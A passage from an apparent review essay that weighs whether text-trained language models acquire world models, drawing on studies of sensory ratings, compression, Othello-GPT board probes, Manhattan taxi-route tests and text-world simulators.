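| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 |

The result for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human group agreed at only 0.46. GPT-4's pitch judgments reproduced a peculiarity of Western listeners, who hear tones an octave apart as especially similar.

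The three highest scores are for qualities that people routinely measure and describe in numbers. Marjieh and colleagues presented colours as the codes web designers use, such as #FF0000 for red, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. Much of the similarity between two colours can be calculated from these codes. Books on music theory explain why notes an octave apart sound alike. By contrast, few people have recorded how different an oboe sounds from a bassoon. This suggests that text conveys quantities well when people have measured and recorded them. The same may be true of spatial layout, since text is full of addresses, distances and directions, and researchers have used probes to extract rough maps from language models.

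People blind from birth can learn a lot about colour from language. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born with little or no sight responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. A blind person can learn the shape of a banana by touch, but has to learn from other people that bananas are yellow. This is weaker evidence about text-only systems, because blind people already know from touch what objects and surfaces are, and can connect what they hear about colour to that knowledge.

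### Smelling a flower and moving a leg

Xu and colleagues tested a much wider range of words. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales and compared the answers with ratings from thousands of people. Six scales measured how much people experience something through a given sense, such as how much they experience "flower" by smelling. Five measured how much they experience it by moving a given part of the body. The other seven covered properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting or how easy to imagine something is.

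The researchers then checked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general scales, they found no evidence that the model fell short. The same was true in four of 24 comparisons for the senses and two of 20 for movement, and all of those six involved GPT-4.

Browning and LeCun would predict this order, with movement last. But the questions were about human experience, not how objects behave. A model could misjudge how strongly people associate "flower" with the torso and still predict that a flower wilts without water, while one that matched human ratings perfectly might fail to work out how to keep a bicycle upright. The study shows that text conveys the feel of the body poorly, but that feel is only part of the knowledge a planner needs.

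Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, ran a similar test on 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, several of them sensory. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, against an estimated maximum of 0.89, and larger models did better. The models fell much further short when asked to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into categories such as sensory experience, emotion and word association, then compared each category's share for each word with its share in people's answers. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, whereas the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states, and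 larger models weren't reliably better.

So a model can have information about experience but not use it the way a person would unless someone asks for it. That resembles LeCun's complaint about reliability. However, free association has no right answers, so an unusual list of associations isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Whether networks for text and images converge

If text contains most of the structure of the visible world, a network trained on text should organise things much like one trained on images. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that the two kinds of network become more alike in this way as they grow. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. To test it, researchers use captioned pictures. For each picture, they find the others that the image network represents most similarly, then check whether the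 language network yields the same matches from the captions alone.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports the hypothesis. It reports that image and language networks trained on separate data converge on a shared structure, even when a picture has several captions and a caption fits several pictures. This structure also reflects subtle distinctions that match human judgments.

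*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) criticises the original tests for using small collections in which each picture had exactly one caption, and finds that the trend levels off with newer language models. For example, given a picture of a car, the image network retrieves a car in the same pose, while the language network retrieves a caption about the same model of car in any pose. Two networks can therefore both identify the items as cars and still organise them differently. This looks like reporting bias, since people who describe a photograph seldom mention the angle of the car, which a robot would need to know to open the car's door.

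Poor captions may partly explain the levelling off. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. But agreement between a text network and an image network is still well below agreement between two networks of the same kind.

In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that no linear map can align the two kinds of representation. They trace the mismatch to the data, so they expect it to persist however large the networks become. This is compatible with the experiment by Merullo and colleagues, in which a linear map was often enough to produce accurate captions, because a caption needs only the information that people put into captions. Text and images share broad categories, but the evidence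 is against the strong claim that enough text would make images unnecessary.

### What training on images adds

The leading models also learn from images. To estimate how much this helps, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which had learned from images, with the earlier text-only models GPT-3.5 and PaLM. The newer models improved most on the scales most closely related to vision. The strength of a scale's link to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the correlation with people's visual ratings rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4, while the correlation for foot and leg movements rose only from 0.38 to 0.58.

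Marjieh and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same model. GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.15 higher than the older models' average for colour, but it was also 0.16 higher for pitch and for taste, which pictures don't convey. They attribute the improvement to better training on text. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4's judgements of the sensory content of words were closer to people's than those of GPT-4o, a later model that handles sound as well as images. Models that had learned from images had no clear advantage in Cheng and Cotterell's pronoun test either, though images in training could hardly have supplied the missing pronoun.

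None of these comparisons isolates the effect of images, because the models also differed in size, the text they were trained on and their later training. A fair experiment would train two models of the same size on the same text, add images or video for only one of them, and then test both on the same written questions about unfamiliar physical situations, such as which of several oddly shaped stacks will fall or what a lever will do when someone moves its pivot.

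Even this experiment would be biased towards text, because its questions could cover only situations that people can describe in words, which are the ones a model is most likely to have learned about from text. Equal scores would show that images add little to verbal reasoning about physical things, but not whether images or video help a system judge how hard to grip a wet glass. To find that out, researchers would have to let each model control a robot.

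## Whether predicting text well requires modelling the world

People describe the world unevenly, but what they write still depends on the events, people and thoughts behind it. Defenders of language models mainly argue that a network can therefore predict text as well as possible only if it represents those things. If they are right, training on text produces a world model even though nobody designed it to, and LeCun's third premise is false.

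Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the argument its best-known form in March 2023. In a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text "a projection of the world". His example was a detective novel with a complicated plot, in which the detective announces the murderer's name on the last page. Sutskever argued that a network has to understand the story to predict that name. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

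Sutskever told Huang that visual information gets into text slowly, so more text can to some extent substitute for images. He didn't claim that text is as informative as sight, but things that are hard to learn from a few billion words may become easier to learn from trillions.

### Prediction as compression

Sutskever trusted prediction because he thought that anyone who compresses data really well must have found all the regularities in it. A method called arithmetic coding can turn any predictor into a compressor. The coding program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the token that actually occurs, divides that part in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. Then it stores a number from the final interval. Good predictions leave a wide interval,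 which takes few digits to specify. A token with predicted probability q adds about −log₂ q bits, so a probability of 1/2 adds one bit and a probability of 1/1,024 adds ten. Pretraining minimises the average number of bits per token.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. It compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3% of their original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. It also compressed patches of grey-scale photographs to 43.4% or 48.0% (the paper gives both figures), compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, so it must have picked up the patterns in each patch from the pixels it had already processed. This shows a general ability to find patterns, but not knowledge of what the photographs depict.

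The Wikipedia result is also weaker than it looks. Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, and its parameters take up 140 times as much space as the data it compressed, so it could have memorised some of the text. Any compressor can also be used as a predictor, including gzip, which nobody thinks has a world model. So the argument has to be that prediction close to the best possible requires understanding, not that all prediction does.

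*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) notes that language models which compress better also tend to perform better on other tasks. Sutskever's argument predicts this, but so does the simpler explanation that larger models are better at most things.

### What the loss rewards

The training loss has two parts. Let p be the true distribution of the next token and q the model's prediction. The average cost per token, called the cross-entropy, is

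H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor. D(p‖q) is the divergence, the extra cost of the model's mistakes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂[p(x)/q(x)].

Suppose that half of all writers would continue a certain sentence with "tea" and half with "coffee". A perfect model gives each word a probability of 1/2, and its average loss is one bit. A model that gives "tea" 90% and "coffee" 10% has an average loss of 1.74 bits, of which one is entropy and 0.74 is divergence. Training can reduce the divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones, but not the entropy, which depends only on the writers.

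Nobody knows the entropy of ordinary text, or therefore how much divergence remains. Researchers who fit formulas to the loss of increasingly large models find a floor that the loss approaches. That floor may be the entropy, or it may also include loss from regularities that networks of this type would never learn.

Sutskever's example of the detective novel shows how little understanding the plot can reduce a model's total loss. With ten equally likely suspects, a model that hasn't followed the plot has a loss of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, on the murderer's name. If the clues settle the matter, a model that has followed it has almost no loss there. But a novel has about 100,000 tokens, and at 3 bits each (Chinchilla's rate on Wikipedia is nearly that) the loss over the whole book is 300,000 bits. Solving the murder reduces that total by about 0.001%. Predicting ordinary words better by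 a hundredth of a bit per token would reduce it by 1,000 bits, or about 300 times as much.

The clues may not identify the murderer, either. *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories* (2025) describes a tension between coherence and surprise, which the genre's rules of "fair play" are meant to resolve. If the author withholds a decisive clue, some of the 3.3 bits are entropy that reasoning can't remove. But following the plot probably also helps a model predict many other tokens, such as what the murderer avoids mentioning, so it saves more bits than those saved on a single name.

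The incentive is therefore real but tiny, and the argument also needs a premise about what training finds once the network has learned the easy regularities. One reason for optimism is that training adjusts the network in response to its errors. Once a network predicts common phrases about as well as anyone could, they no longer push its parameters in any consistent direction, and rarer regularities account for more of what it still learns. Relatedly, *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) proposes that loss falls so smoothly as models grow because natural data contains ever rarer features and larger models learn more of them. Small improvements can then matter a great deal, and Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* suggests that the last few tokens a model gets wrong may be disproportionately valuable.

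OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 is evidence that models can learn some rare regularities from text. According to the essay *scaling hypothesis*, GPT-3 could do arithmetic and unscramble anagrams after being trained only to predict the next word. Sums and anagrams make up very little of the internet. But these abilities don't show that a model will learn every regularity a world model needs, especially those that reduce its prediction loss by only a few bits over an entire book.

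### An observer's beliefs inside a network

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call Sutskever's intuition "natural, but not formal". They make it precise by using text from a known source. The source moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who knows the rules but can't see the state has to infer it from the tokens. If b(i) is the observer's probability for state i, then after token x the new probability for state j is proportional to

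Σ b(i) · P(x, j | i),

where P(x, j | i) is the chance that a source in state i emits x and moves to j.

One of their examples is a source that repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit. An observer who has just seen "01" knows that the next digit is the random one. An observer who has seen only "10" can't tell whether a 0 or a 1 is due. Both should give 0 and 1 equal probability for the next digit, but the first can be sure that the digit after that is 0, while the second should think it is probably 1. A network that kept only its next-token prediction would lose information it needs one step later, so training on the next token can make a network represent more than the next token.

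Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on such sources. For one source, the observer's possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points, and a linear probe recovered the same fractal from the network's internal activity. The probe still worked on held-out data when fitted to only 20% of the examples, but failed to recover the fractal when the researchers shuffled the beliefs. In another source, every third digit depends on whether the two random digits before it match. The distances between the network's representations followed the distances between the observer's beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

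These experiments show that prediction can produce an implicit model of a hidden state. But the sources had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and the researchers did not test whether the networks update their beliefs by the formula. The hidden states behind ordinary language far outnumber the dimensions of any network's activity, so a language model would have to compress its beliefs. It may well discard distinctions that barely improve its predictions, possibly including who the murderer is.

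### Agents that reach many goals

The sources in these experiments take no actions as input, so the results don't bear directly on LeCun's kind of world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) address that kind directly in *General agents contain world models*, proving that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model that predicts the effects of its actions.

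Suppose a robot has a switch that turns on a lamp with probability P. A researcher lets the robot either press a green button and then try to get *at most* k successes in 100 presses of the switch, or press a red button and then try to get *more than* k. The robot can't change P, so a competent robot chooses whichever result is more likely. If it chooses green when k is above 70 and red when k is below 70, P must be about 0.7. By repeating this for every state and action, the researcher can reconstruct the rules of the robot's world from its choices alone.

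Let n be the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ its greatest failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The error in each reconstructed probability P is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 when n is 101, and 0.007 when n is 10,001. Longer goals require a more accurate model, while an agent that pursues only immediate results may need none. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The method recovered the world's rules with a low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

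The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and sees the whole state. It also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random, as language models usually do, though randomising agents must have a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

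This theorem is the best formal support for LeCun's first premise. It shows that agents that are general in the required sense cannot simply look at the world instead of modelling it, as Rodney Brooks thought a robot could. But it proves only that the agent's behaviour contains a model, not that the agent plans with it.

The theorem also threatens the third premise. If an agent built on a language model can reach a wide range of multi-step goals in a software system, it must contain a predictive model of that system, however it was trained. LeCun can reply that such agents can't do this in kitchens or on roads, so the theorem gives no reason to think they model the physical world. That reply is sound for now, but it makes the third premise depend on what the agents can do. If a language-model agent became reliable at housework, LeCun could no longer argue that it lacked a world model, though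 he could still say that the world model came from reinforcement learning or images rather than from predicting text.

Richens and colleagues think the theorem strengthens the case for building explicit world models, since a general agent must learn one. A language-model company could equally conclude that it doesn't need to build one separately, because training an agent on enough tasks will produce one.

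### Shortcuts

The argument from prediction is about the best possible predictor, whereas real networks only have to do well on the text they are given. In a detective novel, a network could ignore the clues and favour the character who seems least suspicious. Suppose this character is guilty half the time, and the other nine suspects are equally likely to be guilty the rest of the time. Compared with treating all ten suspects as equally likely, this shortcut lowers the average loss on the culprit's name from 3.3 bits to 2.6, without the network working out who did it. The network could still reduce the remaining loss by following the clues, but if a shortcut worked perfectly on the training text, there would be no loss left to reduce.

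Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same tokens, so even perfect prediction doesn't reveal which one produced the text. They expect networks to learn the simplest one. That is plausible, but the simplest process that fits the training text may not be the one at work in the world, and the two could differ in situations nobody has written about. Experiments on networks trained on games and maps test how often this happens.

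A model may predict Jane Austen's next sentence poorly only because it imitates her prose poorly, so it also helps to test its grasp of plot separately from its grasp of style. *can language models predict the next twist in a story* (2024) proposes giving a model about 900 words of a novel at a time, asking what will happen next, and comparing the answer with the model's own summary of the following passage.

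### A model of writers

The murder in a detective novel is invented, and the author decides who committed it, so a network that predicts the murderer's name has modelled a writer. Sutskever said something similar when he told Patel that a network can deduce people's thoughts, feelings and ideas from the text they produce. But people are often wrong, and the best prediction of what a mistaken person will write next repeats the mistake. For example, many people believe that the colour red enrages bulls, when it is the movement of the cape that provokes them.

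This is a serious objection to treating a language model's output as a report on the world, but a weaker one to the claim that it contains a world model. To predict what both a cartoonist and a vet will write, a network has to represent both the myth and the facts, and infer from the context which of them is writing. Some text also depends little on anyone's beliefs. A tide table records the movement of the sea, so extending it correctly requires some model of the tides. The objection is strongest for subjects that writers have neither understood nor recorded, including much of what people do with their hands.

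Sutskever also suggests that a network could surpass the people it learned from if someone asked it what a person with far greater insight would do. The argument from prediction can't establish this. Nobody with that much insight contributed to the training text, so the loss never measured how well the network predicts such a person.

### Watching and acting

A network trained on records of other people's actions can draw wrong conclusions from its own actions. Suppose it was trained on medical notes in which doctors prescribed insulin after a blood test. In those notes, the prescription is good evidence that the patient has diabetes. If the network then prescribes insulin without a test, it may predict that the patient has diabetes, because it treats its own prescription as evidence of a test result that a doctor had seen.

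Text contains some information about the effects of actions. Reports of clinical trials describe what happened when researchers assigned treatments at random, and people often explain why an action worked. Zhu adds that next-token prediction can also train a network to choose an action or to infer which action led to a known result, depending on what the text gives first. Training through interaction can then strengthen what the network has learned. So the objection applies mainly to text-only predictors after pretraining, and less to agents trained on the results of their own actions.

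Even an agent that achieves many goals in one environment may not have a full causal model of it. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can perform perfectly without representing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. In a kitchen where a warning light is on whenever the hob is hot, a robot could cook well without representing that the heat causes the light. If the bulb failed, the robot might touch the hot hob because the light was off.

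## Tests for world models inside language models

Arguments about the best possible predictor don't settle what real networks have learned, so researchers test the networks in three ways. They read the state of a world out of a network's internal activity, change that activity and watch the output, or check whether the network behaves consistently in situations that look different but are really the same.

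A successful probe shows that a network's activity contains some information in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. The activity has so many dimensions that some linear map may pick out a fact that doesn't affect the output, as Li and colleagues warn in their paper on definitions. Researchers also need to try the probe on an untrained network, because even random connections preserve some information about the input.

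Researchers can test whether a network uses the information in its internal activity by changing that activity, as Radford and colleagues did with a neuron that tracked the sentiment of reviews. But the result applies only to the situations tested, and the network may have other ways of reaching the same answer.

Consistency tests measure only behaviour. Two histories that lead to the same state allow the same continuations, so a network with an accurate model should accept the same ones after both. A failure shows that something is incoherent, but not what. A large enough lookup table would also pass.

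### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type network on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty, and nothing in the data described the rules or the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version and 5% for the second, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the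 researchers retrained the network after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on games with any of the four openings, the retrained network made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% or more for an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe, with one hidden layer, misclassified 1.7% of squares for the network trained on random games, compared with about 26% for an untrained one.

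The decisive experiment edited the board inside the network:

1. The researchers gave the network part of a game and read the board with the probe.
2. They chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe reported a black disc there.
3. They repeated the adjustment in the later layers, which would otherwise have brought back information about the old board.
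4. They compared the network's most probable next moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

Over 1,000 cases, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Without the edit, its predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the new board. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. The network can't have memorised the legal moves for those boards, because no sequence in its training data led to them.

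The failure of the linear probes turned out to be the researchers' mistake. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, pointed out that the network predicts moves for both players in turn. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on whether they are black. When they trained a linear probe to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", it was right about 99.6% of squares. They could then edit the board by adding a single vector to the activity x in each layer,

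x′ = x + αp,

where p is the direction the probe uses for, say, "mine" and α sets the size of the change. This left 0.10 errors per case, against 2.72 without the edit. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers looked for the wrong categories.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the network represents which discs each move captures. It has therefore learned something about the effects of actions, which a representation of the board alone would not show. But it doesn't update a stored board one move at a time, as LeCun's world model would. According to Nanda and colleagues, that would take about as many layers as there are moves in a game, and the network has eight layers while a game can have up to 60 moves.

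The result extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples. They also found that the models had learned similar features.

### Local rules alongside the board

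If the network always worked out the board before the legal moves, a probe should find the correct board in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct moves in the earlier layer, starting around the middle of the game and more often towards the end. By then most squares are full, and an empty one is increasingly likely to be a legal move. The network may be using a shortcut, such as checking whether the empty square has certain discs around it.

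Yet when Nanda and colleagues edited the network's representation of the board in 1,000 end games, its predictions still followed the edit, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network seems to combine a model of the board with local rules of the kind Mitchell calls "bags of heuristics". So the edits show that the board representation affects its predictions, but not that it explains everything the network does.

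### Places and dates in Llama models

Othello-GPT learned from nothing but moves. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for similar structure in Llama 2, a family of general language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models the names of places and recorded the activity at the last token of each name. They did the same for things with a date. If A is the table of recorded activity and Y the table of true coordinates or dates, the probe is the set of weights W that minimises

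‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the data.

*Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024) summarises Gurnee and Tegmark's results for places. They used three collections of place names, covering the world, the United States and New York City. They compared linear probes with nonlinear ones and concluded that the language models represent location linearly. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports that linear probes also recovered the latitude and longitude of cities from two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo.

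*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) examined the smallest Llama 2 model in more detail, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data on 29,503 songs, books and films from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. The dates lay along a curve in the space of the model's activity, and a probe fitted to half of the items could predict where the other half fell on the curve.

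These maps are weaker evidence than the Othello board. Li and colleagues doubt that the maps are "learned" in their sense of the word, since word counts alone may yield a rough map. City locations are also fixed, whereas the Othello board changes with every move. A network could place Lyon correctly and still give poor directions to it.

### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that both probes and accurate next-token predictions can hide serious faults. For example, in a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks a column at random nearly always makes a legal move because the columns are rarely full. Yet the program contains no information about the board.

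Their remedy relies on a result called the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Let L(q) be the set of all continuations that are legal from state q. In a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, described without redundant states,

if q₁ ≠ q₂, then L(q₁) ≠ L(q₂).

Two different states always differ in some legal continuation, but that continuation may be long, so a test of one token at a time can miss the difference. Vafa and colleagues check whether a network accepts the same continuations after two different histories that lead to the same state. They also check pairs of histories that lead to different states, where the network should accept continuations that are legal only after the first history when they follow that history, and reject them when they follow the second.

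The researchers took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consisted of a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under simulated variations in traffic, and a third on random walks. The networks had up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest training set contained 91 million sequences. The network trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of the start and destination pairs that were not in its training data.

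| Test | Shortest routes | Routes with varied traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal (rounded) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same continuations after two routes to one state | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinguishing continuations recognised | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes with random detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
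| Valid routes with random detours at 50% of turns | 0% | 0% | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the third network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had some streets that ran in directions contradicting their labels and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. When the researchers added random errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the drawing stayed much closer to Manhattan, so random errors don't explain the result.

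The network with the impossible map handled detours very well. The networks that failed badly on detours were those trained only on efficient routes, which included few examples of recovering from a wrong turn. People who summarize the study usually merge these two findings, and report that the network gave good directions but failed on detours because its map was impossible. An incoherent map does make failure more likely, but the variety of the training data mattered more here.

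The same contrast appears in Othello. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the two original networks. The one trained on random games did well on the tests, and unexpected moves hardly affected it. The one trained on championship games failed to group most pairs of openings that led to the same board, and its play broke down immediately after unexpected moves. Ordinary probes and next-move tests had shown much less difference between the two networks.

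### Orbits without gravity

A network could also have a world model that works for its original task but doesn't help it learn related ones. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving a trained network a small amount of new data and examining how it generalises. For example, they assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each Othello position, train the network on a few labelled games and have it label others. A network that organises games by their boards should give the same label to any two games that end in the same position.

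Their main experiment uses planets. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from their shape, an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the shape by a force,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

which depends on the two masses and the distance r between them, and which applies to much more than orbits. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted planets' paths accurately, even in systems it had not seen. Then they trained it further on a small set of examples giving the force on a planet at each point. Its predictions of the force were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best fitted them and found a nonsensical law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

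In Othello, the networks generalised according to which moves were legal next, not the state of the whole board. This is compatible with the successful probes, because a network can represent the full board and still rely on cruder information when it learns a new task. Training rewarded the networks only for predicting moves, so positions with the same legal moves needed the same output. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks with a stronger tendency to generalise by the true state learned new tasks better.

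The orbit result is good evidence against the idea that accurate prediction automatically reveals the underlying laws. It is weaker evidence on whether a network could discover gravity from suitable data. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict every path, and training did not reward learning anything more. Language models also have an advantage over this network because their training text includes Newton's law.

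### What the training objective encourages

Some of these faults may come from predicting one step at a time. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) test whether networks can infer facts that follow from what they have seen. In one of their artificial worlds, "left" and "right" are opposites, so if going left from state 2 leads to state 1, going right from state 1 must lead to state 2. They trained networks on 95% of the transitions in worlds with 1,024 states and tested them on the rest, all of which followed from the training transitions.

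The researchers compared two ways of presenting the same paths. In next-state training, the network received every state along the path, so it could learn each transition separately. In compositional training, it received the starting state and the actions but not the states in between, so it had to combine the actions. With next-state training, the networks scored no better than chance on the missing transitions, even when they were larger or trained longer. Compositional training raised accuracy to an average of 96% for three kinds of rule: opposite actions, actions whose order doesn't matter, and actions equivalent to two others in succession. Neither method worked for cycles, where repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

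The researchers then fine-tuned language models of up to 4 billion parameters on facts about 512 people. When the facts were written like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models' accuracy on unstated facts averaged 1%. When they were written like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", accuracy was 73% for inferring grandparents and 45% for reversing "successor" and "predecessor". But the models never learned to reverse "parent" and "child", possibly because a parent can have several children. In one artificial world, accuracy fell from 95% for facts that followed directly to 49% for those that needed one intermediate inference and 15% for those that needed two.

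Detkov and Thomson trained networks in a simulated house. Those trained to predict the next image were right about missing transitions only half the time, while those given compositional training were right 83% of the time for opposite movements and 93% for movements in a different order. When the networks predicted the state instead of an image, those trained on the next state did no better than chance. This is a problem for both sides of the argument, because LeCun's basic formula also predicts the next state from the present state and an action. Detkov and Thomson did not test a JEPA, whose representations are learned, but leaving out visual detail was not enough by itself. Their result may also help to explain Othello-GPT's success, because a list of moves does not show the boards in between.

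Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, change the objective in another way, by training a network to predict several tokens ahead. This brings together the representations of histories that share a future, but it can also create illegal shortcuts. Trained on the paths A→C→E and B→D→E, a simple model began to favour A→D, a step it had never seen, because C and D both lead to E. To discourage this, Zhong and colleagues add a penalty,

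‖ĥ − h‖²,

where ĥ is the network's prediction of its own later representation and h is the representation it actually forms. They report more legal routes and better recovery from disruptions, including on the Manhattan taxi task. The penalty resembles the training of a JEPA, so LeCun could claim some support from it, though the network still predicts tokens.

There is also evidence that transformers can learn models good enough for planning. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, used worlds in which each action requires certain facts, adds some facts and deletes others:

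s′ = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a).

The networks were trained on sequences of actions, each labelled as possible or impossible, but never on the facts themselves. The researchers extracted explicit rules from the trained networks, which standard planning software could use to reach new goals from new starting points. This is an action-conditioned world model in LeCun's sense, learned from symbols alone. But the worlds were small and exact, the training data included impossible sequences, and the best ordinary transformer needed a modified attention mechanism, the part that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on.

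### Language models as simulators of text worlds

Defenders of language models can fairly object that a small network trained only on taxi routes may not represent a large one trained on much of the internet, though the same objection applies to the favourable results from Othello. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues also tested some larger models with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it allowed the same further statements after both only 21% of the time. The best model on this measure, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, reached 53%. These models all predate reasoning models, which might check the possible arrangements one by one.

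Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, directly test how well more recent language models predict the effects of actions. They use programs that describe a situation in text, accept a typed action and describe the result. The programs simulate household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), adventure games (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). The language model has to predict the program's response to each action. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the program's text exactly and correctly states whether the task is complete.

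| Environment | GPT-5, three examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Success kept in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 67% | 77% | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld | 49% | 73% | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld | 44% | 49% | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop | 66% | 57% | 79.1% | 67% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

The last column concerns the fine-tuned model. The researchers let seven AI agents act inside its simulation, replayed their actions in the real program, and divided the resulting success rate by the same agents' success rate when they worked in the real program from the start. A score of 96% means that the agents succeeded almost as often with actions worked out in the simulation as with those worked out in the real program. Using a simulation to plan in this way is close to the use LeCun has in mind for a world model.

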